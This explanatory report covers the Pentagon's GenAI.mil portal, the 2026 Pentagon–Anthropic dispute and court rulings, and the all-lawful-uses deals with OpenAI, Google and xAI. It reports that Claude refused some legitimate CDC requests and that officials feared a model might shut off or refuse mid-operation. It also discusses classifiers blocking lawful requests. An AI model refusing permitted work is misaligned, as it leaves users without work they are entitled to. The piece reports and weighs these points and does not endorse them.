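Experts also worried about how people would use the site. Tyler Saltsman, whose company sells military AI systems, warned that staff would paste in more sensitive context than necessary to get a better answer. Another expert, Withers, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that there was "a risk of overconfidence" in systems that can be quite unreliable. Purtilo thought the more a team relies on AI, the stronger its critical thinking needs to be.

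In June, Michael responded to such concerns by saying there is "risk in everything". He said the department had clear policies and guardrails, and compared them to the rules for a web browser, which also forbid certain searches. The comparison works better for misuse than for mistakes, because a ban on certain searches does not help an employee notice a plausible but false sentence in a report to Congress.

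Training lagged far behind use. At launch, the Pentagon promised free training, but by May 2026 it had trained just over 30,000 people, about 2.5% of the 1.2 million users at the time. In June, Michael said 50,000 had signed up and there was still a waiting list. A new task force began placing AI specialists inside operational units (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*).

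Staff cuts made AI output harder to check just as the department introduced the tools. Glassman said the department had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation program, and that the war with Iran was adding to the work of those who remained. An office that replaces experienced employees with AI may save time but have fewer people who can recognize a bad answer.

### What it costs

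None of the launch announcements includes a price. Google's $200 million Pentagon agreement covers Gemini's use on GenAI.mil, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026). By October 2025, the Pentagon had obligated roughly $2 million under that agreement, which would come to about 67 cents for each of the three million people.

The 67-cent figure seems too low to cover a year or more of heavy use by half a million people. The Pentagon may have added money to the agreement since October or may pay for the computing some other way. Google may also be charging very little, as it did for civilian agencies.

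The funding for ChatGPT Mil is equally unclear. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI had been preparing it for almost two months, but the value of its prototype agreement had grown by only the one extra dollar. Either ChatGPT Mil is funded through another agreement, or OpenAI did the early work without new money from the prototype agreement.

The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes "continued support for the GenAI.mil platform", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization*, and money for new AI capabilities and infrastructure. The Pentagon is also asking for close to $30 billion for military supercomputers and other computing infrastructure, a far larger project than the portal. The two are connected because every chatbot question uses computing power. Stanley said in September that the spread of AI "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and wanted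 the department to reduce the cost by matching the size of each model to its task.

### Whether three suppliers make the Pentagon less dependent

The Pentagon wants to avoid relying on any one lab. It said that adding Grok would help eliminate vendor lock-in, and an official told Vincent that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". In February, an official said the site might add a fourth model, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026).

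The policy was mostly not put into practice until the end of August. Google was the site's only supplier while the Air Force was retiring its own chatbot and the Navy was requiring everyone to move to it. If Google had withdrawn Gemini that spring, most staff would have had no comparable tool ready. Now, if a lab demands a higher price or objects to a particular use, two rivals are already on the same site and cleared for the same data.

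The models are not perfect substitutes. A defense official told Nextgov that he preferred Gemini for search and ChatGPT for text-based work. An employee can type the same question into either, but an agent built with Google's tool, a custom chatbot in ChatGPT or a playbook in Grok will not necessarily run on another company's product. Soon after the launch, another defense official warned that GenAI.mil looked like "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". Stovepiped products don't work together, and adding two more does not solve that problem.

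A large supplier would also be hard to replace quickly. If Gemini were no longer available, OpenAI and xAI would need enough protected computing capacity to serve its users. Adding a new lab could take months, judging by how long ChatGPT Mil took.

Competition on GenAI.mil weakens each lab's bargaining position more than it weakens the three labs' combined position. If one company refuses a use of its model, the Pentagon will probably turn to the others, so the refusal may change little except that company's own involvement. The Pentagon would find it much harder to avoid a limit that all three insisted on, because it has moved so much office work onto their products.

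CDAO is now called the Super Intelligence Office, according to an announcement reproduced by Soldier Systems. The published user counts don't yet separate Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. That breakdown would be the best test of the policy, since having three suppliers offers little protection if nearly everyone still uses Gemini. Relying on one supplier will matter more if the Pentagon carries out its plan to put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks in the same way.

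## The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute that shut Anthropic out of the Pentagon began in the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil site. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction in its usage policy. It wanted an all-lawful-uses term instead, which would let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without a human deciding on each attack.

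Much of the public record of the dispute comes from one of two lawsuits Anthropic later filed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the negotiations in detail in her August 2026 ruling.

### Three months of drafts

From December 2025 to early March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei based the two exceptions on how the models behave. He argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch from Claude if it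 decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the Pentagon's demand to every AI supplier. In a strategy memo, he told the department to put "any lawful use" language into each contract for AI services, under a heading that favored "Hard-Nosed Realism" over "Utopian Idealism". The memo left Michael less room to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would now depart from department policy and give the company terms that its rivals did not have.

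The mistrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Michael never identified anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

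Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Lin found that the private emails stayed respectful.

### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

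He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, and declare it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

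The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that relied on it heavily, including the Pentagon, got six months to phase it out. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time.

Hegseth then directed the Pentagon, in a post on X, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud services to the government and runs Claude on its infrastructure, to choose between the military and Anthropic.

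On March 2, the next business day, Michael wrote the formal justification, a four-page risk memo, and called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the order to March 5, and Bot Mutiny dates it to March 6. The order covered every Pentagon system and network, the department's technology purchasing lists, and its contractors' work. Claude therefore never reached GenAI.mil, where the negotiations had started.

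### What the civilian agencies did

Several agencies acted within hours of Trump's post. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its platform for testing AI, and said it stood with the President. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor.

Over the following days, the Treasury ended its use of Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used the company's AI. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has no role in military operations, also stopped using Anthropic's products.

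Lin blocked the civilian ban on March 26, less than a month after it began. GSA later negotiated a new discount with Anthropic. HHS had announced in February that it would disable Claude, but was still using it in October.

### The Pentagon's best case

The Pentagon's central argument is about accountability. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and commanders answer to elected officials. If a supplier adds its own limits, a company executive can overrule those officials on a legal operation. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, conceded that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. But in a statement published by the institute, he argued that a company cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

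According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing a swarm of incoming drones has no time to call, and planners could not count on getting an exception even if the company always granted one.

The Pentagon also worried about behavior that a contract does not control. Anthropic shapes Claude through training, and nobody can fully inspect the result. In 2025, the CDC found that Claude refused some of its legitimate requests. Anthropic explained that the CDC was using the commercial model, and it worked with the agency on a fix. Lin saw no evidence of malice or negligence, but the incident showed that a company's safeguards can unintentionally interfere with a government user's work.

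These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. To justify a formal designation as well, the government pointed to contractors, many of which build Claude into their own products. The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and still end up using Claude through another company's system.

The argument is weak because it applies to every lab. The government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The difference, by the government's own account, was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic.

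### Anthropic's best case

Anthropic argues that AI could make practical some forms of surveillance that the law does not forbid. An agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records about ordinary people, but in the past it had the staff to examine only a few of them closely. A model could read them all and assemble a profile of each person, perhaps without breaking any law. An all-lawful-uses term would not protect people in such a case, because their protection had come from the amount of work required.

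The argument about weapons is a more ordinary one about product fitness. A product can be unfit for a legal use, and its manufacturer is often the first to know. Anthropic had not tested its models for lethal autonomous warfare, so it had limited evidence that they were unfit, but the lack of testing also gave the Pentagon a reason for caution.

Anthropic objected that the government had gone far beyond ending a contract when it labeled the company a danger to the country and told others not to deal with it. The company did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business.

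The Pentagon can fairly reply that someone has to decide where "mass surveillance" begins, and that Anthropic's executives have no public mandate to do it. However, "veto" exaggerates their power, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms. If it believed the Pentagon had broken them, it could complain, sue or withhold the next version of its model.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts on March 9. The case before Lin covered Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code.

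Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared that foreign-made components could expose military networks to attack. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it or otherwise subvert it. The Secretary can exclude a supplier from such systems because of this risk, but he must first find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress.

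Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts. Openly insisting on a contract term is quite different from hiding malicious code, and she found no reason to think that Anthropic would go from insisting on terms to hiding such code.

The government's technical case had also narrowed. On March 17, Michael warned in a sworn statement that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it could not access a model after delivery, and said the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before approving it. A week after his first statement, Michael filed another that discussed only the risk of tampered updates. By the summer, the government no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use.

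Lin also found procedural faults. The letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it himself while negotiating with the company.

#### Why she found retaliation

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government did not dispute the second point. On the first, Lin held that a company can speak on a matter of public concern even when the subject is its own contract.

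She relied largely on the government's own statements as evidence of its motive. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Nobody in the government had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public, and the ban came one day after Amodei's statement.

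The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin thought the record suggested otherwise, because officials had kept negotiating over the same refusal while publicly punishing the company. She concluded that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic and would probably have reached a deal with it afterwards.

Her reading of the motive is persuasive for Trump's order and Hegseth's post, which covered agencies and companies with no connection to military systems. It is less certain for a narrow exclusion from the Pentagon's own networks, because officials who sincerely wanted a contract term allowing all lawful uses might also have excluded a company that had not spoken publicly.

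Lin also held that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond. The government admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic, but he had never withdrawn the order.

Lin ruled partly against Anthropic. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. On one claim, she ruled for five agencies, including HHS and NASA, because they had taken only interim steps.

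She canceled the designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and barred the government from enforcing its directives, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. But she left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the government had rarely used, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment noted. Only the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under the act.

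On April 8, that court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness".

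MeriTalk reported that, with Lin's March order also in force, Anthropic could work for civilian agencies but not for the Pentagon. Defense contractors could use Claude for other customers but not in their Pentagon work.

At the May 19 hearing, Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026). Her colleagues Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

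On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with the judges splitting the same way as before. Katsas wrote the majority opinion. Bot Mutiny explains the reasoning in detail.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but it held that the definition requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

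Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI that remains "trapped in amber". Reuters quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail.

The two courts accepted much the same facts. The Pentagon can test a new version of Claude and reject it, but if it keeps rejecting new versions, it falls behind. Lin thought the power to reject versions was enough protection, at least to the extent that no urgent need justified skipping notice. The D.C. Circuit considered the Pentagon's dependence on new versions part of the danger.

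The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on March 19 and considered the company's reply before refusing in June to reverse its decision, so the majority concluded that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. It also said Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over the less intrusive option of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor.

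The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of its advocacy.

Henderson objected to the majority's broad reading of "manipulate". The word appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean deliberate, deceptive interference. She did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor that was "honest and upfront" about its restrictions.

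Her reading fits the list better. Under the majority's reading, almost any lab could pose a supply-chain risk, because every lab decides during training what its model will refuse. The Pentagon's decision to exclude a lab would then depend mostly on whether the Secretary is content with its terms. The majority's best answer is that judges are poorly placed to estimate military risk and that Congress chose broad words.

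### How both rulings can stand

The rulings concern separate designations under separate laws.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct covered | Covert sabotage or subversion | Manipulation that denies a product's function, whatever the motive |
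| Main reason for the Pentagon's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Allowed because of urgency; any error under the statute was harmless |
| Outcome | Designation, contractor boycott and most agency bans struck down | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain upheld |

A company can fall under the broader definition without meeting the narrower one. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252 but held that they did not control a case under the 2018 law, Bot Mutiny reported. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott remain blocked.

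The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same dispute, and Michael supplied much of the reasoning for each. Lin concluded that officials were punishing criticism, but the D.C. Circuit concluded that they were responding to the refusal of a contract term. Each finding applies only to its own case, so the government can obey both courts. But the conflict leaves other suppliers unsure whether they can publicly criticize the Pentagon during a negotiation.

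### Appeals and talks

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that the request's supporters included former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians.

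Two articles in the legal publication Lawfare were encouraging for Anthropic. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggested it had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, though, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

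The petition was still pending on November 20. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction to wait for the D.C. ruling, and that appeal was still open in October, so either result could still change.

The parties had not settled the litigation by late November. They probably came closest to a deal on March 4, when Michael thought the contract language was nearly ready. Anthropic called Amodei's April 17 talks with senior White House officials productive, but those talks concerned cooperation on a new model.

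### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic warned Lin that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and eliminate at least half, and possibly all, of its income from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

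The estimate of billions in lost business was mostly a forecast of what would happen if every measure took effect. Lin's injunction prevented that, and the government cited press reports of growing revenue at Anthropic in April and June. In September, Anthropic still put its lost business in the billions, according to Reuters. The exclusion that survived in court mainly threatens its defense sales, which are part of its public-sector business.

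It is unclear how many contracts Anthropic lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But the government's lawyers argued to Lin that the government had not terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and she attributed the lack of terminations to her injunction.

Contractors may also drop Anthropic when the law doesn't require it. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may legally use Claude for its commercial customers, but keeping two sets of tools and proving they never mix is expensive. Dropping Claude is the safer choice for a company that earns much more from the Pentagon than it saves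 by using Claude.

### What the Pentagon could not quickly replace

The Pentagon's timetable shows how much it relied on Claude. Hegseth called Anthropic a danger to national security and, in the same post, required it to keep serving the military for up to six months. The department had moved most of its classified work to other models by shortly after the 180-day deadline, which suggests Anthropic could have delayed or complicated the department's operations for about half a year but could not have stopped them for much longer.

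Anthropic also gained influence through its new model, Mythos. On April 7, five weeks after the designation, it announced a program to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials and gave government partners access. News reports soon indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to use the model and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it.

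The National Security Agency belongs to the Pentagon, so part of the department was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest was removing the old one. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Officials probably wanted the model's capabilities more than they feared its maker. Other labs' models could take over Claude's existing work, but none could immediately replace a model that finds security flaws better than its competitors.

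Neither side could force the other to accept its terms, so Anthropic kept its two exceptions and the Pentagon kept its policy. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon had to replace a product that its Secretary had praised.

The ruling helped the Pentagon more in bargaining with other suppliers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Henderson wrote that whichever company takes over Anthropic's work must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted versions of the all-lawful-uses term by the time she wrote, but the ruling makes it riskier for them to ask for tighter limits when those agreements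 are renewed.

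## The agreements that allowed all lawful uses

On February 27, 2026, hours after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks and accepted the all-lawful-uses term that Anthropic had refused. xAI and Google accepted similar terms, and by the end of May 1 the Pentagon had classified-network agreements with eight companies. In March, GSA tried to write a version of this term into civilian contracts but pulled back after suppliers objected.

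### What OpenAI accepted and what it kept

OpenAI published the central passage of the contract a day later in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It begins, "The Department of War may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, the two sides had not signed a formal contract when they announced the deal, and by March 2 they had agreed on additional wording.

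OpenAI ruled out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Anthropic had insisted on ruling out the first two, but it wanted exceptions that would apply even where the law allowed a use. OpenAI's limits, in the February wording, mostly follow the law. For example, its models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the passage doesn't require human control where none of those does. The limit on high-stakes decisions works the same way. The February wording therefore doesn't support Tom's Hardware's description of the conditions the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI as "functionally identical" to Anthropic's.

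OpenAI relies on several other protections to make its limits effective:

- The models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon cannot install them on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer.
- OpenAI runs the safety controls and has "full discretion" over them. They include classifiers, separate programs that check how people use the model.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.
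- The contract names particular laws and policies. OpenAI says these apply as they stood at signing, even if the government later weakens them.
- OpenAI can terminate the contract if the government breaks its terms.

Some of these protections go beyond what Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI says its setup lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the limits. If that works as described, OpenAI gave up most of the power to forbid lawful uses but can better see how the Pentagon uses its models.

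The passage that OpenAI published does not clearly contain the promise to lock in current law. It identifies a particular version of only one document, the Pentagon's weapons directive of January 25, 2023. It cites the surveillance statutes by name and year of enactment, and elsewhere it refers to "applicable law", which would ordinarily mean the law in force at the time. The promise may be in another part of the contract.

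The passage also doesn't settle what happens if one of OpenAI's classifiers blocks a request that Pentagon lawyers consider lawful. OpenAI controls the classifier, but the department has a right to use the system for all lawful purposes, consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that its classifiers are part of those protocols, and the Pentagon could reply that the phrase means its own procedures. Insisting on the block would be risky for OpenAI now that the D.C. Circuit has accepted that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk because of restrictions it states openly.

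### Data the government can buy

A promise to obey existing law adds little if the law already permits what people fear. Amodei had made this point to the Pentagon about surveillance. The clearest example is commercial data, such as the phone location records that data brokers sell. US agencies have generally maintained that they don't need a warrant for information anyone can buy.

If a Pentagon office bought a year of location records for phones in an American city, its staff could never go through them all. A model could pick out the phones that were at a protest, trace each one to a home address, and match the addresses to names.

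The objection was sound on the February wording, which gave little protection against this. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes and related rules. Intelligence staff handling private information also had to follow directives requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose. But the office could argue that openly sold records are not private, or that a supervised project with a written purpose is not unconstrained.

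OpenAI first answered that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it. That answer described the department's intentions, and the two sides could still disagree about what counts as mass surveillance.

The March 2 amendment addressed domestic surveillance much better. It forbids intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" and states that the Pentagon understands this to include tracking people through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

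The amendment seems to forbid something the law allows, since there would have been little reason to mention purchased data if the limit covered only surveillance that is already illegal. On this more natural reading, the project to identify protesters would breach the contract. A government lawyer might object that the limit does cover only illegal surveillance, because it begins with "Consistent with applicable laws".

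The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a gap, though. An analyst searching the same records for a foreign agent might have the model build profiles of hundreds of Americans without anyone deliberately tracking them. Amodei had worried about this kind of unintended collection. Records without names might also fall outside "identifiable information" until the model is used to identify the people in them.

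OpenAI's classifiers would probably struggle to tell a permitted search from a forbidden one, because the requests can be almost identical. The difference may lie in who owns the phones or why the analyst is asking. A cleared employee could ask about the purpose, but only if the Pentagon shares enough about the operation.

The timing makes the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic harder to explain. OpenAI announced the limit on purchased data on March 2, the day Michael wrote his risk memo about Anthropic, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. The Pentagon was therefore willing to accept at least one written limit on lawful surveillance. Anthropic may have wanted broader exceptions, or officials may have trusted OpenAI more. OpenAI told the government it opposed the designation and asked it to offer every lab the same terms.

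### Weapons and the cloud

OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on board, and the agreement covers only cloud deployment. The argument is good for a drone that must keep working after losing its radio link, but weaker for a weapon that stays connected, because a model in a data center could choose targets from surveillance images and send the coordinates over the network.

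A human might still approve each target, but approval can become a formality when the model works much faster than the person. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons. The group argues that without a few seconds to think, an operator will approve the machine's choices without evaluating them. OpenAI's published passage sets no minimum time for review.

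### Grok on classified systems

Much less is public about xAI's agreement to supply Grok for classified work. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* dates it to March 2026 and describes its language as similar to that of the OpenAI and Google deals. That suggests xAI also accepted lawful use as the standard, but leaves unclear who controls Grok's safety settings, a point on which OpenAI's and Google's terms differ sharply.

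Senator Warren had reason to ask Hegseth for a copy of the agreement that March, because Grok had made antisemitic posts the previous summer. Outsiders are less likely to discover unreliable answers on a classified network.

By May, xAI was part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the department had already deployed tools from OpenAI and SpaceX for military scenarios, and that new agreements would extend their use to everyday operations.

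### Google signs despite a staff protest

On April 27, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject a classified deal the company was negotiating. They included staff from Google's AI lab, DeepMind, and more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," they wrote in a letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They also feared that the military would use their work in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways."

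The news site The Information reported the next day that Google had signed. The letter had far fewer signatures than the 2018 protest against Project Maven, and its signatories could not invoke Google's pledge against building AI for weapons because the company had dropped it.

Google's full contract with the Pentagon is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, so its reported terms come from The Information's source. As summarized in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), those terms let the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". They also require Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and they give Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. eWeek reported that the deal amended Google's existing agreement,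 which had a $200 million ceiling.

Google and the Pentagon also agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". This wording is weaker than OpenAI's in two ways. "Should not" usually expresses an expectation, while the "shall not" in OpenAI's contract creates a duty. The phrase about human oversight may also apply to surveillance, which would allow mass surveillance under appropriate human oversight and control.

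Google's wording explicitly includes target selection, which OpenAI's published passage does not mention. Google's wording would therefore cover a model that picks targets from a data center, although the Pentagon could still use such a model with "appropriate" oversight.

The larger difference is who controls the safeguards. OpenAI says it will not remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work, but Google agreed to change its settings on request. Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly objected that his employer "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His criticism fits the reported text. If the Pentagon used Gemini for something Google opposed, Google would have trouble showing that the Pentagon had broken a promise.

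Google defended the deal as a responsible way to support national security. It said it was providing access to its commercial models, including on its own infrastructure, on industry-standard terms. It also said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Pentagon told reporters that it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that work without human involvement. If so, firm limits would barely restrict it, and its refusal to accept them from Anthropic was about who sets the rules.

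### Eight companies on May 1

On May 1, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia, and the startup Reflection. Hours later it added the software and cloud company Oracle, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Of the four labs with 2025 prototype agreements, only Anthropic was left out. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that the new suppliers would replace Claude.

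The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a label for systems handling more highly classified information. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) lists combining data from different sources among the planned uses. The common term is "lawful operational use", as quoted by The Washington Times (2026). The Pentagon said the deals would help make the military an "AI-first fighting force".

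The eight companies do different jobs, so the same term affects them differently. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud services that can host other companies' models. Nvidia and Reflection work on open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own computers. A lab that supplies such a model has no practical way to monitor its use or switch it off. If open-weight models become good enough for most classified work, the Pentagon will have less reason to accept the kind of control OpenAI kept.

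Warren complained in July that the Pentagon was expanding its use of AI, including in the war with Iran, while releasing "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Congress could have made the differences between contracts less important by setting limits itself, but at the end of April Axios described it as far from passing rules on military AI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, wanted more openness about the companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before deployment. ARI wanted Congress to have AI systems checked before the Pentagon awards a contract.

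### GSA's clause for civilian agencies

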